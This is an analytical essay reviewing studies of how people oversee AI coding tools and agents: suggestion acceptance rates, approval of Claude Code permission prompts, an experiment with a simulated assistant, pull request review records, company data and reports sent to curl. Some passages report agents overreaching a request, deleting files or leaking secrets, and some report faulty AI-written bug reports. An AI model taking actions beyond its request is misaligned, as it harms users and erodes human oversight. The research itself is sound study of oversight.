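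The GitHub researchers wanted to measure productivity, not how carefully people checked the code. Acceptance rate was a better predictor of how productive people felt than any measure of whether the code survived, although the correlation was only 0.24. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) then used the rate as an indicator of productivity. A rising rate was good news for a company selling autocomplete, but someone worried about review friction might have taken it as a warning that people were checking less.

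Ziegler and colleagues pointed out that a company could raise its acceptance rate without helping anyone if it split each suggestion in two. Say a programmer accepts 27 of 100 suggestions. If the tool showed the first half of each, and the second half only after the programmer accepted the first, the same choices would produce 54 acceptances from 127 suggestions, or 43%.

American users accepted 21.2% of suggestions during weekday working hours and 23.5% at weekends, but the difference probably doesn't reflect carelessness. The day made little difference once the researchers took account of when each person usually worked. People who coded mostly on weekdays accepted fewer suggestions in general, and people accepted fewer than usual when they coded outside their normal hours.

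*Reading Between the Lines* (2022) measured the checking more directly. Twenty-one people spent up to 20 minutes on a programming task with Copilot, then watched a recording of their screen and labelled what they had been doing. They accepted 34% of 1,024 suggestions, with individual rates from 14% to 61%. Checking suggestions took 22.4% of their time, more than any other activity, or roughly three seconds per suggestion. Sometimes they accepted a suggestion at once and planned to check it later, for example when Copilot offered a block of code line by line and they wanted to see the whole block first. More often than not, they checked it next. About half of the participants had never used Copilot before, so regular users may check less.

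The acceptance rate was also fairly low in a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer with AI. Those using the AI-assisted editor Cursor accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and all said they had to modify it. Screen recordings showed the developers spending about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output.

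In this trial, the acceptance rate was low and the developers said they read carefully. But the tools were also unreliable, and the trial did not measure how many of the rejected pieces, or of the accepted ones, were wrong.

The tools have improved since. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the original trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with a plausible range from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR considers the estimate unreliable, mainly because more developers than before did not want to work without AI and declined to take part. For the same reason, 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger. The follow-up did not produce a new acceptance rate, but if newer tools make fewer mistakes, the rate should have risen even among developers who read as closely as before.

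### How often people approve permission prompts

The coding agent Claude Code asks its users for permission before many of its actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%. The increase could mean that people had become less careful or that the agent was making fewer bad requests.

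The approval rate leaves out many actions because users were never asked about them. By the time of the August figures, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. This could raise or lower the approval rate. When people turn off prompts for routine commands, the remaining prompts should be riskier on average, which would lower the rate if people were still reading them.

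Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they still read at least some of what it shows them. But a person may reject a safe plan because they want a different design, so this figure doesn't measure how well users spot danger.

Anthropic also had a research vendor measure m, the false acceptance rate. The vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers refused it, so m was 86.4%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

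The decline is consistent with habituation. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake could not damage their own projects. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was arguing for replacing most prompts with an automated check. People protecting their own files may do better than 13.6%, but they would have to do far better for the prompts to be a dependable safeguard. If dangerous prompts are rare, even catching all of them would barely change the approval rate.

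### Rules that people write for themselves

If people click through prompts without thinking, they might do better to decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions during a day of email and travel. Seven actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

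One group decided on every action. In another, an AI model let eight routine actions through and asked the user about the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones. The third group first wrote rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules stopped the least. In their group 148 of 245 overreaching actions went ahead, or 60%, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. Only 15 of the 148 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Users had approved the other 133 when the assistant asked. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the prompt appeared. The table shows how often people approved overreaching actions when asked:

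| Action | Decided on everything | AI model screened first | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven overreaching actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The last column makes the rule-writers look more permissive than they were, because people who had chosen "never" did not get a prompt. Even counting the actions their rules blocked, they stopped about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided on everything. The experiment does not show why. Their earlier opinions also did little to prevent approvals. Before the simulation, some had said the assistant should never take a particular action, but they approved 24 of the 56 such actions that reached a prompt.

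Some of these approvals were reasonable. An action counted as overreach if the task did not require it, and many travellers would be happy for an assistant to confirm their flight. The session involved no real money or messages and took about 11 minutes.

All the numbers for the formula are available for the group that decided on everything. Seven of 18 actions were overreaching (w = 0.39), and people rejected 6% of the required actions (f = 0.06) and approved 40% of the overreaching ones (m = 0.40). Their approval rate was therefore 73%. If only 1% of the actions had been overreaching and people's error rates had stayed the same, the approval rate would have been 94%, close to Anthropic's earlier figure for Claude Code, and people would still have approved 40% of the overreaching actions. They might have approved a larger share of them, since people tend to miss more faults when faults are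 rare.

### When approving almost everything makes sense

A high approval rate can also be sensible if most requests are harmless. Anthropic thinks most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Suppose reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds, one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and careful reading always catches it. A user would spend nearly three hours reading to prevent one bad action. That is worthwhile if the action would wipe out a week's work, but not if the user could restore the files in a minute.

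Programmers describe something like this calculation. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. People approved requests readily because they had grown familiar with them, had too many to read, wanted to save time, or were running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do. One interviewee said careful review defeats the purpose of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

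In the survey, 20.6% said they approved requests by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so for unexpected requests. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports a similar pattern in usage data. Experienced users approved fewer steps one by one but interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual. These users may supervise as much as before, but at different moments.

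This defence depends on people noticing the requests that matter. In the survey, people reported what they believe they do, but most of Anthropic's testers approved a command meant to look dangerous. Real prompts can be harder to judge because they show a command but not its effects. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. One of Salerno's interviewees had approved an action, and the agent did something they didn't expect.

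Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files and judged that the user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information; some reports fell into both groups. People seldom post about an approval that went well, so the reports cannot show how often approving without reading ends badly. In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, there was harm that nobody could fully undo, such as deleted personal files without a backup or a leaked password.

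## What pull request records show

A pull request's history records the final decision, who commented, how many rounds of revision followed, how long approval took and whether a reviewer asked for changes. These records cannot prove that anyone understood the code, but researchers can use them to compare agent-written changes with human-written ones, and to compare companies before and after they adopted agents.

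### Unreviewed changes in open source

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues examined pull requests from GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Of 33,596 agent-written pull requests, 61.38% had no recorded review. But in repositories where the dataset also contained human-written pull requests, 28.92% of the agent-written ones had no recorded review, compared with 34.52% of the human-written ones.

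The two figures for agents differ because they cover different projects. The study's counts imply that the remaining repositories left 74% of their agent-written changes unreviewed (17,840 of 23,980). In some of these repositories, one person may be directing an agent with no colleague to review the changes. Comparing the 61% with a figure for human-written changes in busier projects would make a difference between projects look like an effect of AI.

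Within the shared repositories, the bigger difference was in who did the reviewing:

| Recorded reviewers | Agent-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 35% |
| AI only | 41% | 35% |
| People and AI | 24% | 14% |
| People only | 6% | 17% |

People helped review about 30% of agent-written changes and 31% of human-written ones, counting unreviewed changes in both totals. But about a quarter of people's comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI system, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with fewer than 2% on human-written changes.

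People wrote an average of 0.43 comments per agent-written change and 0.74 per human-written one, not counting these instructions and other commands to automated tools. Adding back the instructions to AI raises the averages to 0.60 and 0.75, which roughly halves the gap. Neither comparison is clearly fairer, because someone who tells an agent to handle an empty input has probably read the code, but someone who tells it to run the tests again may not have.

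Duma and colleagues counted changes approved without comment as unreviewed, so that group includes some changes that a person read closely and some that nobody opened. They also did not adjust for the size or complexity of the changes.

Findings about the review of agent-written changes also depend on the period studied. For the pull request study behind *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal and colleagues collected the full history of each project in their sample. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects merged had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes.

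Agarwal and colleagues think people were at first willing to merge agents' work unchecked and then began to review it as they would a person's. The mix of projects may also have changed. If teams that require review adopted agents later than people working alone, the share of work merged without review would have fallen even if nobody had changed their habits.

### The person who prompted the agent

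When a programmer asks an agent for a change and then comments on the resulting pull request, GitHub's records show one account submitting the work and another reviewing it. A researcher has to decide whether that programmer is an independent reviewer or an author checking their own work.

Whether agents' work gets more review than people's can depend on whether the person who prompted the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author. Suppose that of 100 agent-written changes, a colleague looks at 50, only the person who prompted the agent looks at 40, and nobody looks at 10. Of 100 human-written changes, a colleague looks at 70. The share of agent-written changes reviewed is 90% if the prompter counts as a reviewer and 50% if the prompter counts as the author, compared with 70% for human-written changes.

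Agarwal and colleagues found that their own result reversed in this way. Of the agent-written pull requests, 40.1% were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%.

When judging whether a safeguard has weakened, it makes more sense to count the person who prompted the agent as the author. Before AI, a reviewed change involved two people, the programmer who wrote it and the colleague who read it. When only the prompter has read an agent's change, it has had the attention of one person, who didn't write it. GitHub's rule is consistent with this, since people who assign a task to Copilot cannot approve the result. But if the question is only whether any human read the code before the merge, the prompter's reading should count.

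Deciding which changes are human-written is also getting harder. These studies mostly classify a pull request by the account that opened it, so code that an agent wrote and a programmer submitted under their own name can count as human. When Duma and colleagues checked their human sample, they removed 1,044 pull requests, about one in six, because bots or AI agents had created them. Such misclassification makes the human and AI groups look more alike than they are.

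### Reviewers who see agents' work repeatedly

Yu and colleagues looked for habituation in 11,429 reviews, made from January to July 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. They put each person's reviews in order and compared the earliest tenth with the latest tenth. Approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews to 42.4%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

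Comparing the first and last tenths of people's reviews makes the change look large, but between the first and second halves, approvals rose by 6.7 points. Just over half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so.

Reviewers may have become habituated and stopped looking closely, or they may have learned that the agents were reliable. Yu and colleagues favour habituation, mainly because reviewers commented less. They think reviewers who had learned to trust the agents would have approved more changes but kept inspecting them as thoroughly.

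That argument is weaker than it sounds, because a reviewer who inspects better code just as thoroughly will find less to comment on. Approvals also probably carry fewer comments than other reviews, so the rise in approvals may explain part of the fall in comments. If approvals carried no comments and all other reviews averaged 1.4, the fall in other reviews from 72.1% to 57.6% of the total would have lowered the overall average from 1.01 to 0.81, almost as far as it really fell, even if nobody read any differently. Real approvals do carry some comments, so this cannot explain the whole fall, but the rise in approvals and the fall in comments are not fully independent evidence.

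Yu and colleagues also found that the typical agent-written change did not get smaller, although a change of the same size can contain fewer faults. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, but both increase together for any one person, and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews from which to separate their effects. Among people who had reviewed work from more than one agent, approvals rose by roughly nine or ten points each for Copilot, Devin and Codex, which suggests that the reviewers changed, not one particular agent. However, all the main agents received updates that year and could have improved together.

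The best evidence of an effect specific to agents comes from comparing their work with human-written changes in the same repositories. In January, reviewers approved agents' work less often than people's (30.7% against 37.8%), but by June they approved it about 10 points more often. If reviewers had become more lenient in general, approvals should have risen for both. The human sample contained 6,618 pull requests, the same number that Duma and colleagues had before they removed those made by bots and agents, so it probably includes some changes mislabelled as human. These would be more likely to hide a difference than to create one.

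The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. That includes time spent waiting for a reviewer, so reviewers could still have spent less time reading.

A second analysis of the same reviews gives the habituation account less support. People came to write fewer comments, but *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) found that the ones they still wrote were about as long at the end (17.5 words) as at the start (17.6). They were also about as specific, measured by how often they mentioned things like file names and line numbers, and about as likely to ask for something definite. This is evidence against skimming, which might have made comments vaguer. It is only mild evidence, because a reviewer who skims and notices nothing leaves no comment to analyse.

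The same analysis suggests that monitoring the language of reviews probably wouldn't help a company spot habituation early. Changes in approval rates helped predict later changes in how technically specific the comments were, but there was little sign of the reverse.

A rising acceptance rate fits either explanation. To choose between them, researchers would need to know how many of the agents' changes were faulty, which Yu and colleagues did not measure.

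Agarwal and colleagues present their trend as the opposite of this one, but both can be true. Yu's team studied reviews that people wrote, up to July 2025. Agarwal's team counted merged changes that no person reviewed, and found that the number fell from mid-2025 onward. Projects could have reviewed more of their agents' changes while regular reviewers wrote less about each one.

### Longer conversations about agents' code

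Once a reviewer objects to something in agent-written code, the discussion tends to last a little longer. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 inline conversations from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds over AI-generated code than over human-written code.

This is weak evidence against the idea that people approve agents' work without engaging with it. The data include only conversations, so changes approved without an inline comment do not appear, and rubber-stamping could become much more common without affecting the average. Extra rounds may also mean that the agent misunderstood the first request. Only 6,519 of the conversations involved a person reviewing agent-written code, compared with 116,874 about human-written code.

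The study also found differences between AI and human review that a simple count of reviewed changes misses. Of the conversations AI reviewers started, 85% to 87% ended after the first comment. Projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. More than 95% of the AI comments proposed improvements or pointed out defects, whereas human reviewers also asked what the code was for and passed on knowledge. In the few cases where an AI system reviewed agent-written code, the same system had nearly always written the code.

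The researchers chose only projects with at least 100 AI-reviewed pull requests, so these projects are not typical. When AI does much of the reviewing, people may be left with the harder discussions, which would make their conversations longer.

### How Chen and Stratton compared companies

Open-source records cannot show what would have happened without agents. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the economists Chen and Stratton (2026) come closer to showing this for companies. They used records from Jellyfish, which sells a platform for tracking engineering teams, and took advantage of the different times at which its customers adopted coding agents.

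Their method is a staggered difference-in-differences design. Suppose company A adopts agents in January and company B in September. Between the previous autumn and the summer, the average review at A lengthens from 10 hours to 16. At B, which does not have agents yet, it lengthens from 10 hours to 12. Something other than agents presumably caused B's two extra hours, and it probably affected A too. Subtracting them from A's six leaves four hours as the estimated effect of agents. After B adopts agents in September, the researchers can compare it with companies that still have no agents. With hundreds of companies and many adoption dates, no single event, such as a recession, is likely to explain the result.

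The estimate is right only if the companies would have followed similar paths if none had adopted agents. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because buying such tools involves security checks, legal approval and pilots, and the time these take has little to do with how fast a company is growing. But the design cannot separate the effect of agents from that of anything else a company introduces at the same time, such as stricter review rules.

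### What happened to review

Chen and Stratton have revised their paper as the data grew. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms up to March. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a November version covering 655 firms and 720,542 engineers up to August. The review figures from the August 2026 version come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the paper. An "issue" here is a ticket for a piece of work, which staff close once the code is in use.

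| Change after a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Issues resolved | Small, not significant | +14%, borderline |
| Time in review | +49% | +56% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |

In the August version, the share of pull requests on which reviewers asked for changes also rose by 12 percentage points, from 13%. The pull requests had not become noticeably larger, so size does not explain the increase. The typical submitted work may have been worse, or reviewers may have become stricter.

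Rubber-stamping should have produced the opposite pattern, with faster approvals, fewer comments and fewer requests for changes. Woodruff, who writes a newsletter about keeping software simple, had claimed that most teams respond to a flood of code by rubber-stamping it, but he withdrew the claim after reading the November version.

Bug reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted agents, and the estimated change was slightly negative. These results are the strongest evidence so far that human review can keep working under a much heavier load.

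In open source, by contrast, requests for changes halved among the reviewers Yu's team followed. Company reviewers may have been more careful because they had to keep working with the code. According to Woodruff, someone already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews. Bacchelli and Bird's respondents at Microsoft had said that such reviewers gave different, usually deeper, feedback. The open-source data also stop in July 2025, and one study measures the share of reviews, while the other measures the share of pull requests.

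### Where the extra reviewing time came from

According to Woodruff, the wait for a reviewer grew by 59.9% and the active review by 58.5%. Active review includes hours when the author is revising or the reviewer is doing something else, so the increase does not mean that people spent half as long again reading each change. Chen and Stratton estimate that the labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. The number of pull requests rose by 35.7%, so the labour on each rose by only about 6%, if both figures cover the same engineers.

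Even so, that is a better outcome than the review-time model would predict, because the model gave its reviewer a fixed 300 minutes a week. With ten changes to review, that reviewer let through 0.45 faults. With 35.7% more changes, the number would double to 0.90 if review time stayed the same, but rise only to 0.56 if review time also grew by 43.4%. These companies seem to have protected review quality largely by moving people into reviewing, while their coding labour fell by 22.7%.

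They may not be able to keep doing this. If most reviews depend on someone who already knows the code, a company cannot expand its review capacity just by hiring. New engineers have to learn the system first, and Osmani and others worry that these engineers will learn less of it when agents write the code.

AI reviewers had taken over little of the code review by March 2026. Nearly 80% of the firms had used them, according to Pipeline Mag, but they appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests.

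### Limits of the company evidence

The finding about bugs is only partly reassuring. A bug enters the count only after somebody reports it, which can take months. A result that is not statistically significant can also be compatible with a modest rise in bugs. The data don't include outages or other incidents, so a company's failures could have become much worse while its number of bug reports stayed the same.

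One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages that AI-generated code had caused. In response, the engineer's company began requiring a senior engineer to approve such code. If many firms did the same, part of the longer review time reflects new rules rather than worse code.

Woodruff points out that the firms are also probably more disciplined than most, since they pay for engineering analytics. Jellyfish checked the manuscript only for confidential information, and Chen and Stratton say the conclusions are their own. Based on a preliminary version, Jellyfish announced that code quality "doesn't seem to be suffering", but it has a commercial interest in software teams adopting AI and measuring the results.

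LinearB, another vendor that sells tools to engineering teams, reports rather different figures. It analysed more than 8 million pull requests and says AI-assisted ones are 2.6 times as large as human-written ones. That ratio compares the 75th percentile of size in each group, 408 and 157 lines, according to Larridin, also a vendor. At the same percentile, agents' pull requests waited 1,055 minutes for a reviewer, while unassisted ones waited 201.

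The difference in size need not contradict Chen and Stratton. LinearB compared two kinds of pull request, and programmers may choose AI for larger jobs. Chen and Stratton compared companies' averages before and after adoption. Those averages would stay the same if programmers gave agents large jobs they would previously have done themselves. The long waits could reflect the same choice, since reviewers tend to put off large changes. But the waits also suggest that reviewers leave agents' work until last, which would fit the longer delays Yu and colleagues found.

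### Code written and software released

If reviewers hold up much of the extra code, software releases should grow far less than the amount of code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found this pattern among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, which reduced the risk that the comparison group was also using AI.

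After developers adopted agents that work alongside them, the lines of code they produced rose by 741%, their pull requests by 65% and their releases by only 20%. Demirer and colleagues added up the effects of autocomplete and both kinds of agent, and found that commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%.

They explain the pattern with an economic model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The important quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. At zero, whichever input is scarcer sets the limit. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If the two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1, that value gives

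output = (½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

where x is the code arriving from the previous stage and h is human effort. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%, unless people also put in more effort. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the ceiling exists whatever the weights.

Chen and Stratton found more requests for changes and a steady number of bug reports, which together are stronger evidence of effective review than the gap between code and finished work in their data. Woodruff attributes that gap to reviewers catching problems and sending work back. That is part of the explanation, but code can also be waiting in a queue, be longer than it needs to be, or belong to projects that nobody intends to release. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in major marketplaces but no increase in total use during the apps' first three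 months, so some of the extra software may have had little value to begin with. They measured quality only indirectly, using measures such as ratings and downloads.

### What faster review would be worth

Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years, according to Woodruff. In their model, if review continues at its current pace, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding does, output rises 341.4%, to about 2.8 times the level in the first case. Such long projections depend heavily on the model, and coding agents are changing quickly, but the difference shows why companies will want to shorten reviews.

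A company could shorten the time to approval with smaller changes, better tests and tools that help people understand code sooner. It could also approve more changes automatically or set targets for merging quickly. Woodruff warns that the two approaches look the same on a manager's dashboard, because the time to approval falls either way. If fewer people understand the code, the company may find out only months later, when something breaks.

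## What reviewers report and what documented cases add

A pull request record shows that someone approved a change, but not how well they thought they understood it or what would have made them reject it. Researchers have to ask reviewers to find out. But people misjudge their own understanding and may describe their habits too favourably, so researchers also need to compare their answers with what they do.

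### Stricter standards for AI-written changes

Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries matched questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. They compared each person's two answers, so differences in strictness between reviewers could not be mistaken for an effect of AI. Among the respondents, 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests.

Of the respondents, 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written changes, and 11.3% said they required less. Respondents also said what they would usually do if part of a change was probably fine but they had no time to verify it. The share who would block approval until someone resolved the doubt was 19.4% for human-written changes and 43.9% for AI-written ones. The share who would approve the change and document the doubt was 19.8% for human-written changes and 5.5% for AI-written ones.

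Respondents also wanted different evidence before approving AI-written changes. For human-written changes, the most common reason to approve was that tests covered the risky behaviour (41.0%). For AI-written changes, only 23.8% gave that reason, while 55.2% needed to have reasoned through the critical cases themselves, compared with 28.5% for human-written changes. If they do this in practice, they are choosing to make the effort that proponents say the old process forced on people.

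The reviewers did not report using more checking methods overall, but running the code moved up in their ranking of how they spend reviewing time, and writing feedback moved down. Reviewers who work this way may catch more faults but teach authors less.

The question about doubt also left out the hardest part of the problem, which is noticing that there is anything to doubt. The researchers told respondents that part of the change remained unverified, but a reviewer reassured by polished code may never notice this.

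### Changes that have passed their tests

The same 239 people supplied the data for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, so its results do not come from an independent sample. Respondents imagined changes that had already passed their automated tests and rated how likely they were to accept each one without asking for more explanation. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely":

| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written |
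|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Reorganising code without changing its behaviour | 52% | 20% |
| Improving performance | 23% | 12% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The drop was largest for reorganised code, where passing tests cannot rule out a change in untested behaviour. The drop was small for security-sensitive code because few respondents would accept an unexplained change to such code from anyone.

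These gaps probably overstate the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about an explanation from a human, which may have prompted people to want one.

Respondents also described when they would postpone or skip reviewing an AI-written change. Nearly two-thirds (64.9%) would do so if it had a vague or generic AI-written description, about half if it was very large and not split into parts, and one in three if the contributor had ignored earlier comments. By refusing to start, these reviewers return some of the work to the author.

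### Authors who cannot explain their own changes

The largest of these surveys covers a single company, a large multinational where developers have wide access to AI. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 people in July and August 2026. About 9% of the people they emailed took part, and each question went to only some participants.

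Interviewees described colleagues who submitted code they had not read. One said that when he asked them why they had done something a certain way, they answered that the AI had done it and they had left it. In the survey, 24% said that at least half the time they encountered authors who could not explain or justify a change. Forty-nine percent said this happened more often than before AI, and 26% said it happened less often.

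Pull request descriptions seem to have improved over the same period. Among respondents, 47% said descriptions lacked necessary context less often than before, while 20% said more often. Descriptions improved while authors understood less, which is what one would expect if a good description is no longer a sign of understanding.

Authors' reputations have also become less useful to some reviewers. One interviewee used to check dependable colleagues' work less rigorously, but now reviews every change as carefully as he would an intern's. This protects him from colleagues' careless use of AI but gives him more work.

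The interviews made some problems look more widespread than they were. Interviewees complained that authors repeated mistakes and handled review comments badly, but in the survey, 31% said authors failed to address comments less often than before, and 24% said more often. The interviewees reviewed unusually large amounts of code, and some worked with old codebases that AI handled poorly, so they may have had worse experiences than most reviewers.

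Most survey respondents used AI in their own reviewing, and 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews. Yet Newman and colleagues found no link between using AI for review and keeping up more easily with the volume of changes. People who had used it reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not. Overload probably leads people to use AI reviewers, so the result does not show that the tools slow them down, but it is evidence against the idea that adopting them will be enough to clear the queue.

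### Stated caution and recorded behaviour

In the vendor-sponsored LeadDev survey that Kerner reports, 82% of respondents said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code, and 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human-written ones. The reviews varied in depth: 58% said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they were mostly checking that it ran and passed its tests. Only 22% said their organisations tracked defects that reached production, so few could find out whether this level of understanding was enough.

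People report that they don't always check work they doubt. In a 2026 survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, 96% said they did not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% said they always verified it before committing it. So at least 48% had some distrust and still sometimes skipped the check. Skipping it could be reasonable for a throwaway script, and few people would say they fully trust a colleague's code either.

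The label experiments by Singh and colleagues and by Butler and colleagues found less caution among reviewers than the surveys did. Rahman and colleagues argue that the two kinds of study measure different things. A label identifies only who wrote the code, but survey respondents may also consider whether they know the author and who will maintain the code.

Records from real projects are mixed. The company reviewers in Chen and Stratton's data became more demanding after agents arrived, as the surveys suggested they would, but the open-source reviewers Yu and colleagues followed became more lenient. The open-source records are more than a year older than the survey by Newman and colleagues, and reviewers may have become warier since.

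Reviewers can also have strict standards and lack the time to meet them. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, and those who said this had become more common outnumbered those who said it had become rarer. One interviewee said of rushed authors, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". I would therefore treat the surveys as good evidence that reviewers know about the risk but weak evidence that they act on it.

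### Security reports to curl

Submissions became much easier to write for curl, a widely used tool and code library for transferring data over networks. Daniel Stenberg founded the project nearly thirty years ago, and it ran a bug bounty that paid outsiders for reporting security vulnerabilities.

During 2025 the project received a growing number of confident, polished reports about vulnerabilities that did not exist. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one that named a non-existent function and described a crash that never happened. According to LWN, a news site that covers free software, Stenberg tried making reporters declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. The project ended the bounty on 1 February 2026.

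The maintainers still identified the false reports by checking them, but they had to spend time disproving each one. The effort of writing a convincing report no longer discouraged people who had found nothing.

Then the reports improved. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) says the junk had stopped being a problem by April, and that 15% to 16% of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. Ending the payments may have helped, but the AI tools were also improving. Maintainers of many other projects told him they saw the same trend, which suggests curl's decision was not the main cause.

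The 2024 figure shows that even when reports took more work to write, more than four in five did not describe a vulnerability, although some of those pointed to ordinary bugs. The effort of writing had limited the number of reports more than it had ensured their quality.

That limit has now gone. By May, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026), reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate. If the confirmed share was about the same, the project had four to five times as many real vulnerabilities to fix and reports to rule out. According to his slides, assessing each report takes hours to days, and better reports take longer. He also quotes an estimate from Contrast Security, a security company, for an AI scan of a large business application. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Assessing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000 in labour.

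In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the reports were typically accurate but far too long, and that the curl project could not responsibly ignore them. The project began handling less serious vulnerabilities in public so that more people could help, a change he attributes entirely to the volume of reports in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). AI-assisted pull requests were also rising steeply. In his weekly email of 24 October 2026, he wrote that he suspected some contributors pasted in long AI-written explanations because they did not understand the changes themselves.

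In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, and the results show why someone still has to read such reports. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The maintainers caught that error, but eleven of the real bugs were still unfixed about two weeks after the reports arrived.

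curl has experienced maintainers, some of whom work on it full time, so its success in sorting these reports says little about smaller projects. Checking a report is also different from reviewing a change, because the reporter tells the maintainers where to look for a fault.

### Two very large pull requests

In November 2025 Joel Reymont submitted a 13,000-line, AI-written pull request to the maintainers of the programming language OCaml. He wanted better support for debugging OCaml programs on a Mac. In his forum thread, *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*, he wrote that he was not a compiler developer by trade and that he used to "sulk" when the language lacked something he needed. The difficulty of the work had kept him from submitting anything like this before.

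The maintainers rejected it. 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request* lists their reasons as copyright concerns, too few people to review it, and a poor fit with the project's practices. The copyright concern came partly from files that named another developer as their author. Reymont's explanation was "Beats me. AI decided to do so and I didn't question it" (quoted in stein, 2025).

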